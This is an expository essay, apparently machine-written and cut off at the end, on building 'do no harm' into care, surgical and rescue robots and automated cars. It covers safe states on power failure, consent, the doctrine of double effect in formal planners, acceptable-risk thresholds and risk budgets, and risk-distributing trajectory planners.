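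Suppose a care robot has lifted a 75 kg man half a metre above his bed when one of its sensors fails. If it cuts the power and its arms go limp, he hits the bed with about 370 joules of energy. Brakes that lock the arms would prevent the fall, but he can't hang there for long. The arms keep pressing on the same patches of skin, and he may have trouble breathing, or panic and try to climb down. The robot needs a way to lower him without its motors, such as a hand crank or a valve that lets the arms sink slowly. A nurse on a night shift must be able to find and use it alone.

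In surgery, whether a robot should stop depends on what its instrument is doing. If it is only holding a camera, it can usually freeze. But a rigid needle held still in the chest can tear tissue that moves with each breath, so freezing may be worse than withdrawing the needle along its entry path. If a clamp is closed around a bleeding artery, the robot must not open or withdraw it. The jaws should stay shut without power, and the surgical team needs a tool to open them by hand once the bleeding is under control.

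### What the designer has to supply

Instead of a single off state, these robots need a safe state for each phase of their task, and a way to reach it with whatever parts still work. For the robot that lifts patients, the plan might look like this:

| Phase | Safe state | How to reach it without power |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the bed | Standing still, away from the patient | Spring brakes lock the wheels |
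| Sliding its arms under him | Arms still, and loose enough for a carer to move | Low-friction joints go slack |
| Holding him in the air | Holding him, then lowering him to the nearest surface | Brakes hold the arms until a carer lowers them by hand |
| Setting him down in a chair | Finishing the movement slowly | A damper controls the speed |

The brakes protect the man while the robot holds him in the air, but they could trap him while its arms are still sliding under him. The robot therefore needs brakes that it can leave open while the arms slide and closed while he is in the air.

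Cruise had a similar plan for faults in its cars. Its *degraded states* ran from 1, a minor fault that could wait until the end of the day, to 5, a total loss of the main driving system. A car in state 3 could still pull over, while a car in state 5 would stop quickly in its lane. The scale sensibly matched the manoeuvre to the car's remaining abilities, but it ranked only the car's condition. A separate collision system had to account for any person the car had hit, and it failed to locate the woman.

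The robot also has to reach its safe state before anyone gets hurt:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{move}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time the robot takes to detect the fault, $t_{\text{move}}$ is the time it takes to reach the safe state, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until someone gets hurt. If a humanoid's legs go completely limp, its centre of mass can drop 0.8 m in about 0.4 seconds. A robot that needs 0.1 seconds to detect the fault and one second to kneel would be too late.

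The designer can make the robot kneel in less time or fall more slowly. The electric motors that robots commonly use resist turning when their terminals are connected to each other, even without a battery. A circuit that connects the terminals when the power fails could therefore make the legs sink more slowly.

A backup battery could also keep the robot under control while it kneels. If kneeling takes 1.5 seconds and 1,000 watts, it needs 1,500 joules, less than a thirtieth of what a phone battery stores, though a phone battery couldn't deliver it that fast. The backup also needs its own wiring and controller, so that one broken cable can't cut off both batteries.

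The emergency-stop button also becomes harder to design. A visitor who hears a patient cry out may press it without knowing that the patient is in the air, so in that phase the button should make the robot hold him rather than cut the power to his support. However, a button with several effects is harder to understand and test than one that always switches the machine off. This design also relies on the robot to identify the phase correctly, and a mistake of this kind sent the Cruise taxi forward. A sensor that detects weight on the arms could reduce this risk by keeping the brakes closed whenever it registers a load, whatever phase the software reports.

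## Harm that is permitted: consent, means and side effects

A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix has to cut through healthy skin. The cut hurts, bleeds and leaves a scar, and it would be a serious assault if a stranger made it in the street. A surgical robot that refused to damage tissue would be useless, so a do-no-harm rule has to allow some injuries.

The usual explanation is that the cut is a harm, but a permissible one, because the patient agreed to it and the operation does her more good than the cut does damage. Hutler and colleagues suggest instead that a robot surgeon should treat a proper incision as no harm at all and only a flawed one as harm. Accidentally nicking an artery would count as harm even in the same operation. On their view, the robot should not have to repeat the weighing that a doctor and patient do when they choose a treatment. (Their wording wavers, since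 they also call the incision an "acceptable harm".)

This is a sensible instruction while the robot is cutting. The surgical plan specifies the cut's location and depth, so the robot only has to detect departures from it. But if a proper cut is no harm at all, the robot has no reason to prefer a 2 cm opening to a 20 cm one when either would do. It's also hard to see why anyone would have to make sure the wound heals, which Hutler and colleagues count among the surgeon's responsibilities.

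### Needles, stiff knees and a patient who says stop

Suppose a robot draws blood from a patient's arm. If only flawed punctures count as harm, the robot does harm only when it misses the vein. This definition could support a reasonable rule, such as calling a nurse after two misses.

A blood donor gives up nearly half a litre of blood and gets no medical benefit, so only her consent can justify the puncture. An unconscious accident victim may benefit from a blood test but can't consent to it. Anyone who says that a proper puncture is no harm has to define "proper" in a way that takes account of consent and benefit, because even a technically perfect puncture wrongs a patient who has refused it.

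Physiotherapy is harder still because nobody can say in advance exactly how much pain is proper, whereas a surgical plan can give the depth of a cut in millimetres. After a knee replacement, for example, a robot might bend the stiff joint a little further each day, which can hurt a lot. Either the robot or a physiotherapist who sets its limit has to weigh the pain against the extra movement. Hutler and colleagues want a therapy robot to be able to explain why it did not break its patient's bone, including what harm it was avoiding. A robot could hardly explain why it stopped bending a knee at 95 degrees if its program did not count pain as a harm.

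Suppose the patient says "stop" while the needle is in her arm. The injury is the same as it was a second earlier and the sample would still be useful, but she no longer consents. If the puncture is a harm that requires her permission, the robot clearly has to stop drawing blood. If its program classes the puncture as no harm, the robot needs some other reason to stop.

If a patient withdraws consent while a robot has a needle in her vein, the robot should take the needle out and press on the vein rather than freeze with the needle still in her arm. If a patient under local anaesthetic withdraws consent during an operation, the robot should make no new cuts, but a surgeon still has to control the bleeding and agree with her how to close the wound. When a physiotherapy robot is exercising a patient's knee, the patient may shout "stop" as a reflex and still want to continue. A button that always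 makes the robot release the knee would be a clearer signal.

It seems best to treat the cut, the puncture and the pain as harms that the patient has permitted within limits. Her permission would cover a particular injury up to a stated size, and would end if she withdrew it. The robot would not have to weigh harm against benefit while cutting, but it would still have reason to keep the cut small.

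### The doctrine of double effect

Consent can't explain every permissible injury, because sometimes there is no time to ask for it. The *doctrine of double effect* covers actions that have both a good effect and a bad one. People usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence (PhilPapers, *The Doctrine of Double Effect*), but Rovie (2006) argues in *Reevaluating Double Effect* that the modern version differs considerably from what Aquinas wrote.

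Suppose a rescue robot smashes the window of a burning car to pull out the driver, and the glass cuts him. The modern doctrine has four conditions:

1. **The act itself is good or neutral.** Breaking a car window is neutral, apart from the cost of the window.
2. **The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.** The robot's goal is to get the driver out, and cutting him is no part of that goal.
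3. **The bad effect is not a means to the good one.** The cuts do nothing to free the driver.
4. **The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.** A few cuts are minor compared with burning to death.

The third condition is the most distinctive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, later versions of the doctrine all emphasise the difference between causing grave harm as a side effect and as a means. Traditional Catholic applications absolutely prohibit killing an innocent person for a good end.

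Surgery fits this condition badly, because the surgeon reaches the appendix by cutting the patient. One solution is to apply the condition only to grave harms such as death. Another is to treat the damaged tissue as a side effect of making an opening, although the opening consists of damaged tissue. *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, a paper on intention and evaluation, calls this difficulty the *closeness problem*. When parts of an act are closely related, it is hard to separate what someone intends from what they merely foresee. A programmer faces the same problem when deciding whether to represent "open" and "wounded" as one variable or two.

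### A do-no-harm rule for whole plans

Formal versions of "do no harm" are rare. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and lists only two under that name. One of them, *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), uses a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner describes each situation as a set of facts, and the designer gives each bad fact a negative number. Some events, such as a train moving forward, happen at fixed times whatever the robot does.

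Their do-no-harm rule makes a plan permissible only if it caused none of the bad facts that hold at its end. To test for causation, the program replays the plan with some of the actions skipped, and does this for every possible combination of actions. If a bad fact is missing at the end of any replay, the plan caused it. In symbols, the plan $\pi$ is permissible if

$$B(\pi)\subseteq B(\pi')\quad\text{for every }\pi'$$

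Here $B(\pi)$ is the set of bad facts at the end of the plan, and $\pi'$ is any version of the plan with some actions skipped. A plan to do nothing always passes, because it has no actions to skip.

The program tries removing combinations of actions, because several actions may each be enough to cause a harm. If a robot leaves two bags on the stairs and either would trip an old man, he still falls when the program replays the plan without one of them. Only removing both bags prevents the fall, which shows that the plan caused it.

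Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) use a simpler test in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. A plan caused a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and was an effect of some action in the plan. Checking this takes only a single pass through the plan, but the test misses the fall on the stairs, because the robot's actions only put the bags there.

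The thorough test takes a lot of computation, because a plan with 20 actions has more than a million versions with actions skipped. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is *co-NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) built a planner that searches for permissible plans by penalising those that have caused harm so far. It can't discard them, because a later action might undo the harm.

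### Harm as a means

Lindner and colleagues also define a rule that forbids harm only when it is a means to the robot's goal. To test this, the program keeps all the actions but deletes their harmful effects, again trying every combination. If the plan fails to reach its goal in any of these replays, the harm was a means.

Suppose a robot's goal is a blood sample and its plan has three actions. It inserts a needle, which opens a small wound. It fills a tube, which is possible only while the wound is open. Then it removes the needle and presses on the wound until it closes. Here is how both rules apply to three versions of the plan:

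| What happens | Bad facts at the end | Do-no-harm rule | Rule against harm as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wound closes and leaves no bruise | None | Permissible | Permissible |
| The wound closes but leaves a bruise | Bruise | Impermissible | Permissible |
| The robot leaves out the last action, so the wound stays open | Open wound | Impermissible | Impermissible |

If the program removes the needle from the plan, there is no bruise, so the plan caused the bruise. If the program keeps the needle and removes only the bruise, the tube still fills, so the bruise is a side effect. An open wound is a means, because the tube can't fill without it.

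Both rules apply only to the facts that hold at the end of the plan. If the wound has closed by then, it violates neither rule, even though the robot opened it on purpose and needed it for the sample. Benninger notes that the do-no-harm rule does not forbid temporary harm. This is a serious gap, because a robot could hurt a patient for an hour for no reason and still satisfy the rule if the pain stopped before the plan ended.

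Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that stay true forever, such as "has been wounded". The do-no-harm rule then forbids every blood test. But the rule against harm as a means can still fail to count the wound as a means, because deleting the fact "has been wounded" doesn't stop the tube from filling. The wound looks like a side effect unless the designer also makes filling the tube depend on that fact.

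Lindner and colleagues show that the rule against harm as a means can forbid a plan that the do-no-harm rule permits, even though it sounds more lenient because it forbids only some harms. Suppose a nurse is going to sedate a man at noon for a scan. He doesn't want a wash, so a robot sedates him at half past eleven and washes him while he can't resist. If the plan ends after noon, he is sedated at the end whether or not the robot acts, so under the do-no-harm rule the robot did not cause that harm. But the robot needed the sedation to wash him, so the rule against harm as a means forbids the plan, which is clearly the better verdict.

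In their version of double effect, Lindner and colleagues add four conditions to the rule against harm as a means. No action in the plan may be bad in itself, at least one goal must be good, no goal may be bad, and the values of all the facts at the end must add up to more than zero. The last condition is weak because it doesn't compare the plan with gentler ones. The rescue robot could smash the window next to the driver's face when it could have used the one on the other side, and the plan would still pass as long as his life counts for more than the cuts.

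### What a robot intends

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes and intends. An action complies if it is not forbidden, its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. The check for means covers every moment up to a chosen time limit, so a wound inflicted as a means still counts even if it heals before then.

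One test of the logic used a runaway trolley heading for two people. Diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person complied with the doctrine of double effect. Pushing someone in front of it violated only the condition that harm must not be the means of achieving the good outcome. Simulating and checking both cases took about four seconds in total, which would be far too slow for a robot that has to catch someone falling.

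In this test, the programmers told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the logic derived the agent's intention from that duty. For other systems, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to the system's intentions at all times. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utilities and available actions, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. If both hit the dog, only the system without that intention complies with the doctrine.

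That is an odd verdict on the collision itself, since nobody would want the dog-hating car to hit the human instead. Some philosophers deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible. But the car's intention is a very good reason to keep it off the road, because it may well swerve towards the next dog when no human is in danger. Intentions therefore seem more useful for deciding whether to approve a robot than for choosing its next action.

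One objection is that robots don't have intentions. When we say that a surgeon intends to heal, we are describing her mind, and a robot's planner may have no mind. Hutler and colleagues find words such as "plan" and "decision" useful for describing robots, but take no position on whether a robot's autonomy requires intentional mental states.

The reply is that the structure of a plan can stand in for intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that a planner's goal is explicit, so a reviewer can read it directly. They count one effect as a means to another if an action that comes before the second effect requires the first. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018), an earlier version of the Freiburg paper, gives a case where this test fails. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob, then Alice. Serving Bob requires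 that he wants tea and happens before Alice is served, so the test counts his wish for tea as a means to Alice getting hers. The deletion test avoids this mistake, because Alice still gets her tea if Bob doesn't want any.

The reply seems right for practical purposes, because a robot behaves differently when harm is a means than when it is a side effect. Suppose a robot plans to keep a confused patient in bed by frightening him. If he isn't frightened, the plan fails, and the robot may try something more frightening. If the fear is only a side effect of the robot's loud motor, a quieter motor would remove the fear and the plan would still work. An engineer can test for this difference without deciding whether the robot has a mind.

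But the reply works only for robots whose plans people can inspect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think a black box that turns sensor readings directly into movements can't be verified. They add that asking such a system for its intentions would mean relying on its honesty. A utility function isn't enough to establish intentions either, because an agent can value something highly without intending it. Most people, for example, would love to win a million dollars, but few make plans that depend on it.

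### Force that protects

Suppose a van is about to hit a man, and a robot pushes him out of the way. He falls and breaks his wrist, but he would have died if the robot had done nothing. The do-no-harm rule for plans gives a terrible result here for a robot meant to protect people. It forbids the push, because his wrist would not have broken without it, and permits the robot to stand still, because the robot would not have caused his death.

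Lindner and colleagues' version of Asimov's First Law is no better. It forbids any plan that ends in a bad outcome another plan would have avoided. Pushing would avoid the death and standing still would avoid the broken wrist, so it forbids both. Lindner and colleagues find the same deadlock in their trolley cases.

The rule against harm as a means correctly permits the push. If the program deletes the broken wrist, the man is still out of the van's path, so the injury is a side effect. Double effect also permits the push, provided that the designer hasn't labelled pushing people as bad in itself. Lindner and colleagues do label it that way in their example of a man pushed off a bridge to stop a trolley. A planner that applied this label everywhere would not save the man from the van, so the label probably has to depend on where the push sends the person.

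The robot also has to push as gently as the situation allows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord include a condition in their informal version that the harmful action must be unavoidable, but they left it out of the formal one because it was too difficult to formalise. How much force is unavoidable depends heavily on when the robot starts to push. If it pushes steadily on a man of mass $m$ and has to move him a distance $d$ in time $t$, the force is

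$$F=\frac{2md}{t^2}$$

The sooner a robot detects an approaching van, the more gently it can push a man out of its path. A van at 50 km/h covers 30 m in about 2.2 seconds. If the robot reacts at once, moving a 75 kg man 1.5 m in that time takes about 50 N, ignoring friction and any steps he takes himself. If it takes a second to react, the force rises to about 170 N, which is above the 140 N industrial limit for lasting pressure on the chest. After 1.7 seconds it would need more than 1,000 N, and the push itself could badly injure him.

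The case is harder if the push knocks the man into a cyclist, who breaks her arm. She gains nothing from the rescue and never agreed to the risk. Double effect could still permit the push, because her injury doesn't help to save him and is much less serious than his death. Hutler and colleagues' strict principle, under which nobody may harm one person to protect others, would seem to forbid the push if the robot can foresee the collision. Most people would probably allow it, at least if the robot had no other way to save him.

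The doctrine began with self-defence, and it also applies when a robot uses force against an attacker. Suppose a man threatens a nursing-home resident with a knife. A robot that grips his wrist to hold the knife away may hurt him, but the grip would work even if he felt nothing, so the pain is a side effect. If the robot twists his wrist until the pain makes him drop the knife, the pain is a means, and the rule forbids it. Designers can apply this distinction by giving the robot a firm grip without programming it to cause pain. But if the robot is too weak to hold him, twisting his wrist may be the only way to save the resident, and a rule that forbids even brief pain as a means would then be too strict.

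## Uncertain harm: how much risk is acceptable

A robot that pushes a man out of a van's path can't be certain that the van would have hit him, or that the push won't break his wrist. Ordinary movements carry some risk too. A robot reaching past a woman to pick up a cup almost certainly won't touch her, but a joint could slip, or she could lean forward. A rule against harm therefore has to cover actions that will probably hurt nobody.

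### Banning every risk

An absolute rule forbids some kind of action however much good it would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a rule implies for an action that only *might* be of the forbidden kind. He considers three answers:

1. Any chance of breaking the rule is enough to forbid the action.
2. The rule applies only when the agent is certain to break it.
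3. The rule applies when the chance of breaking it exceeds a threshold.

Zero tolerance for risk forbids far too much, because nearly every action has some chance of being the forbidden kind. Huemer points out that if nobody may ever risk breaking a promise, every action is wrong, since it might break a promise the person has forgotten. A robot with zero tolerance for risk of harm could not move near people, but it could not stand still either, because somebody might trip over it. The rule would give the robot no guidance, because it would forbid every option. A rule that forbade only actions certain to cause harm would almost never apply, because hardly anything is certain.

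Hutler and colleagues describe a comparative version, in which medical professionals should choose the treatment least likely to cause harm, even if a riskier one could do more good. This rule gives the right answer in a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A doctor can give a patient a drug that will partly relieve her skin complaint. Of two other drugs, one would cure her completely and one would kill her, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The rule favours the partial cure. But suppose this drug has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a rash. Prescribing nothing is then the option least likely to cause harm, so the rule favours that instead. For the same reason, it would usually have a robot do nothing.

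### Small risks add up

A threshold seems the natural repair. Suppose a home robot may make any useful movement whose chance of injuring someone is below one in 100,000. If it makes 10,000 movements a day and each has a chance of 9 in a million, every movement passes. But the chance of at least one injury that day is

$$1-(1-0.000009)^{10{,}000}\approx 8.6\%$$

Over 30 days it rises to about 93%. Nobody would accept such a robot at home, although it never broke its rule.

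The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If they all came from one hidden fault that was either present all day or absent, the daily chance could be much lower. In either case, the daily chance can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is 9% here.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this kind of objection against absolute moral rules. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. Suppose the rule permits shooting him if he is less than 5% likely to be innocent. With two such skiers, each 4% likely to be innocent, each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.8%, so the two shots together seem forbidden. Huemer objects that this violates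 the plausible principle that two rights don't make a wrong.

He finds the same problem in criminal justice. A court that convicts on less than absolute certainty will eventually punish an innocent person, and whoever sets it up knows this. A robot manufacturer is in a similar position. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoids will ship in 2026. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year, the expected total would be about eight people a year. The manufacturers could be almost sure that someone would be seriously injured, even though they couldn't know in advance who it would be.

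The verdict also depends on how we divide the robot's activity into movements. Reaching for a cup could count as one movement or ten, and the same limit on risk per movement is ten times stricter if it counts as one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues more generally that ignoring possibilities below some probability threshold seriously impairs rational decision-making, even if the threshold is extremely low.

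One reply, based on the doctrine of double effect, is that the absolute rule forbids only *intended* harm. A robot could then follow the rule with zero tolerance and still move, because it doesn't intend to hit anyone. Huemer doubts that people can be certain of their own intentions, though this is less of a problem for a planner whose goals an engineer can read. The main drawback is that nearly all the injuries robots cause are accidents, which this rule would not restrict.

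### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give a better reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. They argue that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. Each skier has a claim against anyone who might shoot him, but the pair has no claim of its own. So if the risk to each skier is acceptable, both shots are permissible.

For robots, this means the threshold applies to each person's total risk rather than to the risk of each movement. If a delivery robot passes 10,000 pedestrians once each in a day, each of them faces a risk of 9 in a million. If a care robot makes all 10,000 movements beside one patient, she faces a total risk of 8.6%, and the manufacturer can't use the reply to excuse it. The reply also doesn't address the eight expected victims of the humanoids, because no single owner faces more than a small risk. That problem is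 left to someone else, presumably a regulator.

A limit on the total risk to each person can be divided unevenly among a robot's movements. Suppose a robot may have at most a 1% chance of injuring a particular resident over ten years. If that risk were spread evenly over 36.5 million movements, each would have to carry a risk below one in 3 billion. But most movements happen nowhere near her and add almost no risk. If nearly all the risk comes from lifting her twice a day, each lift may carry a risk of about one in 730,000, and designers can focus on making the lift meet that limit.

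A risk budget also avoids Huemer's paradox, which requires two actions that are each permissible *whether or not* the agent does the other. Under a budget, the first action can use up the allowance for the second. People accept this about money, and it seems just as reasonable for risk.

A risk budget works badly if the robot enforces it rigidly. A robot that had used up its daily budget by four in the afternoon would refuse to help a resident to the toilet, and she might go alone and fall. Resetting the budget at midnight is also arbitrary, and two robots with separate budgets could expose her to twice the risk. Designers should probably use the budget when they set the robot's speeds and forces, and have the robot compare the risk of helping with the risk of refusing.

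### How engineers choose the level

Safety engineers accept a higher chance of a bruise than of a broken hip, because risk depends on severity as well as probability. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer would have to buy a £50 padded cover that halves the chance of a fracture, but would not have to pay for a £100,000 redesign that prevents one bruise in a century.

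Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses rough limits on the risk of death. It treats one in 1,000 a year as the most that workers should face and one in 10,000 a year as the most for the public. It regards a risk below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. These figures depend on judgement as much as on science.

Robot standards also limit how often a safety function, such as an emergency stop, may fail. The usual requirement for industrial robots has been *performance level d*, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A function that meets this requirement has less than a 0.9% chance of such a failure in a year of nonstop operation. The failure would hurt someone only if they needed the function before anyone repaired it.

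There is less agreement on how to measure acceptable risk for automated cars. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the criteria take several forms, including deaths per year, severe accidents per year and a "positive balance of risk", which makes them hard to compare with a particular system's risk. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) proposes weighing risk against benefit, as regulators do for medicines, and uses other kinds of transport to make a first estimate of the accepted risk.

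Even with an agreed scale of severity, the choice of risk measure can change the decision. Suppose a robot is taking a kettle to the table. The short route carries a one in 2,000 chance of severely scalding someone, a harm that scores 100 on the scale. The long route carries a one in ten chance of bumping someone's elbow, a harm that scores 1.

| Measure of risk | Short route | Long route | Better route |
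|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.05 | 0.1 | Short |
| Harm that 99.9% of trips don't exceed (*value at risk*) | 0 | 1 | Short |
| Average harm in the worst 0.1% of trips (*conditional value at risk*) | 50 | 1 | Long |
| Worst case | 100 | 1 | Long |

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same effect for automated cars and concludes that no path is best under every measure. One of its settings effectively limits the probability of a collision to 0.001. A limit like this on injuries would allow the short route and rule out the long one, yet most parents would surely choose the long route if their child were in the room. The worst-case measure has a different problem, because a fatal accident is conceivable on almost any route.

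### A planner that distributes risk

A robot's path also affects *who* bears the risk. A car that moves away from a truck protects its passengers but may come closer to a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that makes this choice explicit. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.)

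The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk of each to every road user. A neural network predicts where the others will go and how uncertain this is, which gives the probability of a collision. A second model estimates the harm:

$$\Delta v=\frac{m_2\,u}{m_1+m_2},\qquad H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\,\Delta v+b)}}$$

Here $m_1$ is the mass of the road user at risk, including any vehicle, and $m_2$ is the mass of the other party. Their relative speed $u$ depends on both speeds and the collision angle, and $\Delta v$ is how much the collision changes the first road user's velocity. The constants $k$ and $b$ come from American crash reports, with separate values for people inside vehicles and people without protection, and $b$ also depends on the area of impact. $H$ runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg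 pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model deliberately leaves out age and gender, which prevents discrimination but also prevents the planner from giving an old man extra room for his frailty.

The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by $H$, taken at the most dangerous moment of the path. Four principles then contribute to the cost of a path:

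- **Total risk** ($J_B$): the average risk over all road users should be low.
- **Equality** ($J_E$): the differences between their risks should be small.
- **Greatest harm** ($J_M$): the worst injury that could happen to anyone should be as mild as possible, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility** ($J_R$): the risk to someone who creates the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, counts for somewhat less, but never for nothing.

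$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B\,(J_B-J_R)+w_E\,J_E+w_M\,J_M$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each principle matters. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge, since a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing danger.

The fifth principle is a *maximum acceptable risk*. The planner rejects any path above this limit if another path is below it, so the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner compares the paths on risk alone, leaving out speed and comfort. This avoids the deadlock that Scheutz found in lists of forbidden actions. It also avoids the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot allowed no risk of collision can't move through traffic or a crowd.

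But the limit applies to the risk of each plan, not of the whole journey, and the car makes ten plans a second, or 36,000 in an hour's drive. The plans overlap heavily and most carry almost no risk, so simply adding up their risks would not give the risk of the journey.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a "selfish" planner that accounted for only the car's own risk, it greatly reduced the highest risks to other road users, while the car's own risk stayed similar. They weighted the principles equally but did not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car.

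Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, took the weights from an online survey instead. The 247 participants, mostly young German men, on average gave total risk 53.5% of the weight, greatest harm 34.7% and equality 11.7%. The thesis adds up the harm scores of all the simulated accidents. Pedestrians and cyclists are part of "other road users" here:

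| What the planner considers | The car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| The car's own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No explicit risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

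The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish one. But the planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well for them and slightly better overall, so most of the gain seems to come from counting other people's risks at all. The principle of greatest harm, which is meant to protect the worst-off, did badly for everyone. It ignores probability, so it can accept a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that almost certainly won't happen. Accidents were rare, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

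The combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 with no limit on acceptable risk to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a stricter limit of one in a million. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the scripted drivers, who never brake and so rear-end a car that slows down. Real drivers usually brake, but a robot that stops abruptly in a busy corridor could cause a similar collision.

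Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticize the earlier planner for estimating risk only from the car's own perspective. A car in another driver's blind spot can detect him well and rate the situation as safe, even though he doesn't know the car is there. Their planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do next.

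In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced the car's perspective with those of other road users raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective. A planner that used only the others' perspectives gave the worst overall result, because it put so much risk on the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose the other drivers' levels of uncertainty by hand, so a real car would still need a way to estimate them. The same idea applies to a care robot, which should keep further away from a patient who has her back to it.

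### Fewest injuries or the most equal risk

Lowering the total risk can conflict with protecting the person most at risk. Suppose a hospital robot has to push a heavy cart past three patients and can take either side of the corridor. Their chances of the same injury, per million trips, are:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Right side | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

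A robot that minimises total risk keeps left. One that protects Anna, the person most at risk, keeps right, which causes two extra injuries per million trips. A robot that aims to equalise risk also keeps right. Geisslinger's principle of greatest harm doesn't favour either side, because the worst possible injury is the same on both.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is in Anna's position on later trips. If patients change places at random, each faces an average risk of about 3.3 per million on the left and 4 per million on the right, so everyone has reason to prefer the left. If Anna's bed always stands at the narrow spot, she bears most of the risk for everyone's benefit and could fairly complain. The robot can't detect this by comparing the risks of a single trip. The hospital would have to record each patient's risk over time or move Anna's bed.

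### When the probabilities are unreliable

All these methods need probabilities. Engineers know these fairly well for a brake or a relay but much less well for a *learned controller*, a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. Geisslinger's planner accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go but not about whether the car has detected them. He also notes that the planner's predictions assign some probability to places where no vehicle could drive, so it underestimates the chance of a collision.

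Rare errors in a robot's risk estimates can account for most of the actual risk. Suppose a controller estimates the chance of hitting someone at one in a million, and the estimate is right in 99% of scenes. In the other 1%, perhaps because a child is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data, the true chance is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate.

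Testing can reveal such errors, but it takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, a manufacturer must run its robots for about 3 million hours without one. This would take a thousand robots four months of running day and night, and a major software update could invalidate the result. Agility's robots have logged 65,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would be enough to show only that the rate is below about one in 22,000 hours.

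When a scene looks unfamiliar, a robot can assume the risk is higher and slow down. Tolksdorf (2026) describes a car that accounts for uncertainty in pedestrian detection when it chooses the least risky manoeuvre, and reports safety benefits. But too much caution leads to the freezing robot problem again, because a terrible outcome is always possible in an unfamiliar scene.

A fixed limit on speed and force still works when the controller's estimates are wrong, but it doesn't prevent a robot from gently handing a patient the wrong pills. A robot with unreliable estimates should ask a nurse to check before it takes an action such as handing out pills.

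## Conflicts between avoiding harm and the robot's other goals

If a care robot asks a nurse to check every pill before handing it over, it makes fewer mistakes, but its patients wait longer for their medicine. Most precautions similarly take time, reduce comfort or leave work undone. The word "first" in the maxim suggests that avoiding harm comes before speed, comfort and finishing the work, and a designer can build that into a robot in at least three ways. A *hard constraint* is a condition that no plan may violate, whatever the benefit. Under *strict priority*, the robot picks the least harmful plan and considers its task only to break ties. A *weight* lets the robot trade harm against benefit but makes harm count for more.

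### Conditions that no plan may break

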